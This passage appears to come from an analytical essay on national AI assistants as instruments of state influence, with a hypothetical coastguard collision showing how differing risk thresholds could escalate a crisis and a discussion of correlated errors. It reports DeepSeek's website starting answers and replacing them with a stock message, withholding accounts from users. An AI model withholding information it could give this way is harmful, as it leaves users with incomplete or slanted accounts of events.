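An exported assistant can give its home state influence abroad, but only if it favours that state's position on a subject foreigners ask about, does so in a language they use, and is used often enough for the effect to last. The CPD Blog post on ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek calls such assistants "an extension of state power". State television offers a precedent. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok, cites research on audiences in 19 countries in which watching CGTN, China's state broadcaster abroad, shifted attitudes towards China.

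Research has found that people listen to a "Chinese" chatbot as readily as an American one, which makes such influence easier. But DeepSeek's slant was also found to shrink or vanish in English, which makes influence harder, at least for now. An importer that can run and retrain the model can also protect itself that way. The same conditions apply to American assistants, which have far more foreign users.

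People in different countries could also stop sharing an account of events, if most people in each country relied on a domestic assistant and those assistants disagreed about what had happened. Different value emphases wouldn't be enough to cause this, because two publics can agree that police arrested twenty taxi drivers and still disagree about whether they should have. Assistants that withhold information would do more damage than assistants that emphasize different values. Pacheco and colleagues saw DeepSeek's website begin to answer some questions and then replace the text with a stock message, so its users missed an account that the model could have given them. The Shanghai interviews suggest, though, that some people get round this by asking two assistants. Huang and colleagues worry about a split within one country, with people who trust the government using one assistant and people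 who don't using another.

### A collision at sea

Assistants with different emphases might also make a crisis worse, even if both sides had the same facts. Suppose a coastguard ship from Arland collides with a fishing boat from Belmar in waters that both countries claim, and two fishermen drown. Both governments have the radar tracks, radio recordings and a video, and they agree that the coastguard ship crossed ahead of the boat and that the boat, which had reported engine trouble, turned too late.

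Neither government knows what the other will do next, and an official in each capital asks an assistant whether to send a warship. Both assistants estimate a 30% chance that the other side is about to seize the area. As with the crash evidence, the threshold for acting depends on how bad it would be to send a warship needlessly and how bad it would be to hold back when the other side does move.

Arland's assistant puts security first and treats being caught unprepared as nine times as bad as a needless show of force. This gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so it recommends the warship. Belmar's assistant puts harmony first and treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Its threshold is 50%, so it recommends a telephone call and a joint search for the bodies.

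When Arland's warship sails, Belmar's assistant raises its estimate that Arland means to seize the area from 30% to 60%. Its values haven't changed, but the new estimate is above its threshold for recommending a warship, so it recommends one too. By evening the two navies are facing each other, although the assistants never disagreed about the collision.

The difference in emphasis is only part of the cause. Both warships would have sailed at once if both assistants had a threshold of 10%, and neither would have sailed at 50%. But the difference also causes a misunderstanding. Belmar's assistant would never send a ship on a 30% suspicion, so it infers that Arland must be planning something. If it had known about Arland's low threshold, it would have treated the ship as much weaker evidence of a plan, and its estimate might have stayed below 50%. Governments that use such assistants therefore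 have a reason to tell one another how the assistants are set up, much as they already announce military exercises.

Real officials can also consult colleagues, follow standing orders and make phone calls. The tests of crisis advice showed no clear link between a model's home country and how readily it escalates. The example could happen, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

### When different advice is safer

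If every government used the same assistant, they could all make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant has a 10% chance of misreading the radar track as an attack. If Arland and Belmar share it, there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If they use two assistants with that same error rate that err independently, the chance that both are wrong falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one is wrong rises from 10% to 19%.

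Diversity among national assistants helps when the danger is that everyone makes the same mistake at once. For example, if the world's health ministries might all dismiss a new disease, one ministry that gets better advice can warn the others. Diversity helps less in a standoff between two navies, where one government's mistake may be enough to start a fight.

The benefit also requires assistants that make mistakes independently of one another. A Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen may share Qwen's mistakes, and Humain's Arabic model may share MiniMax's. Ten national assistants built on two foreign models could provide little more protection than two assistants. For this purpose, having different teams train the models on different data matters more than giving each model its nation's values. A government could get much of the benefit by asking several unrelated assistants the same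 question, wherever they came from.
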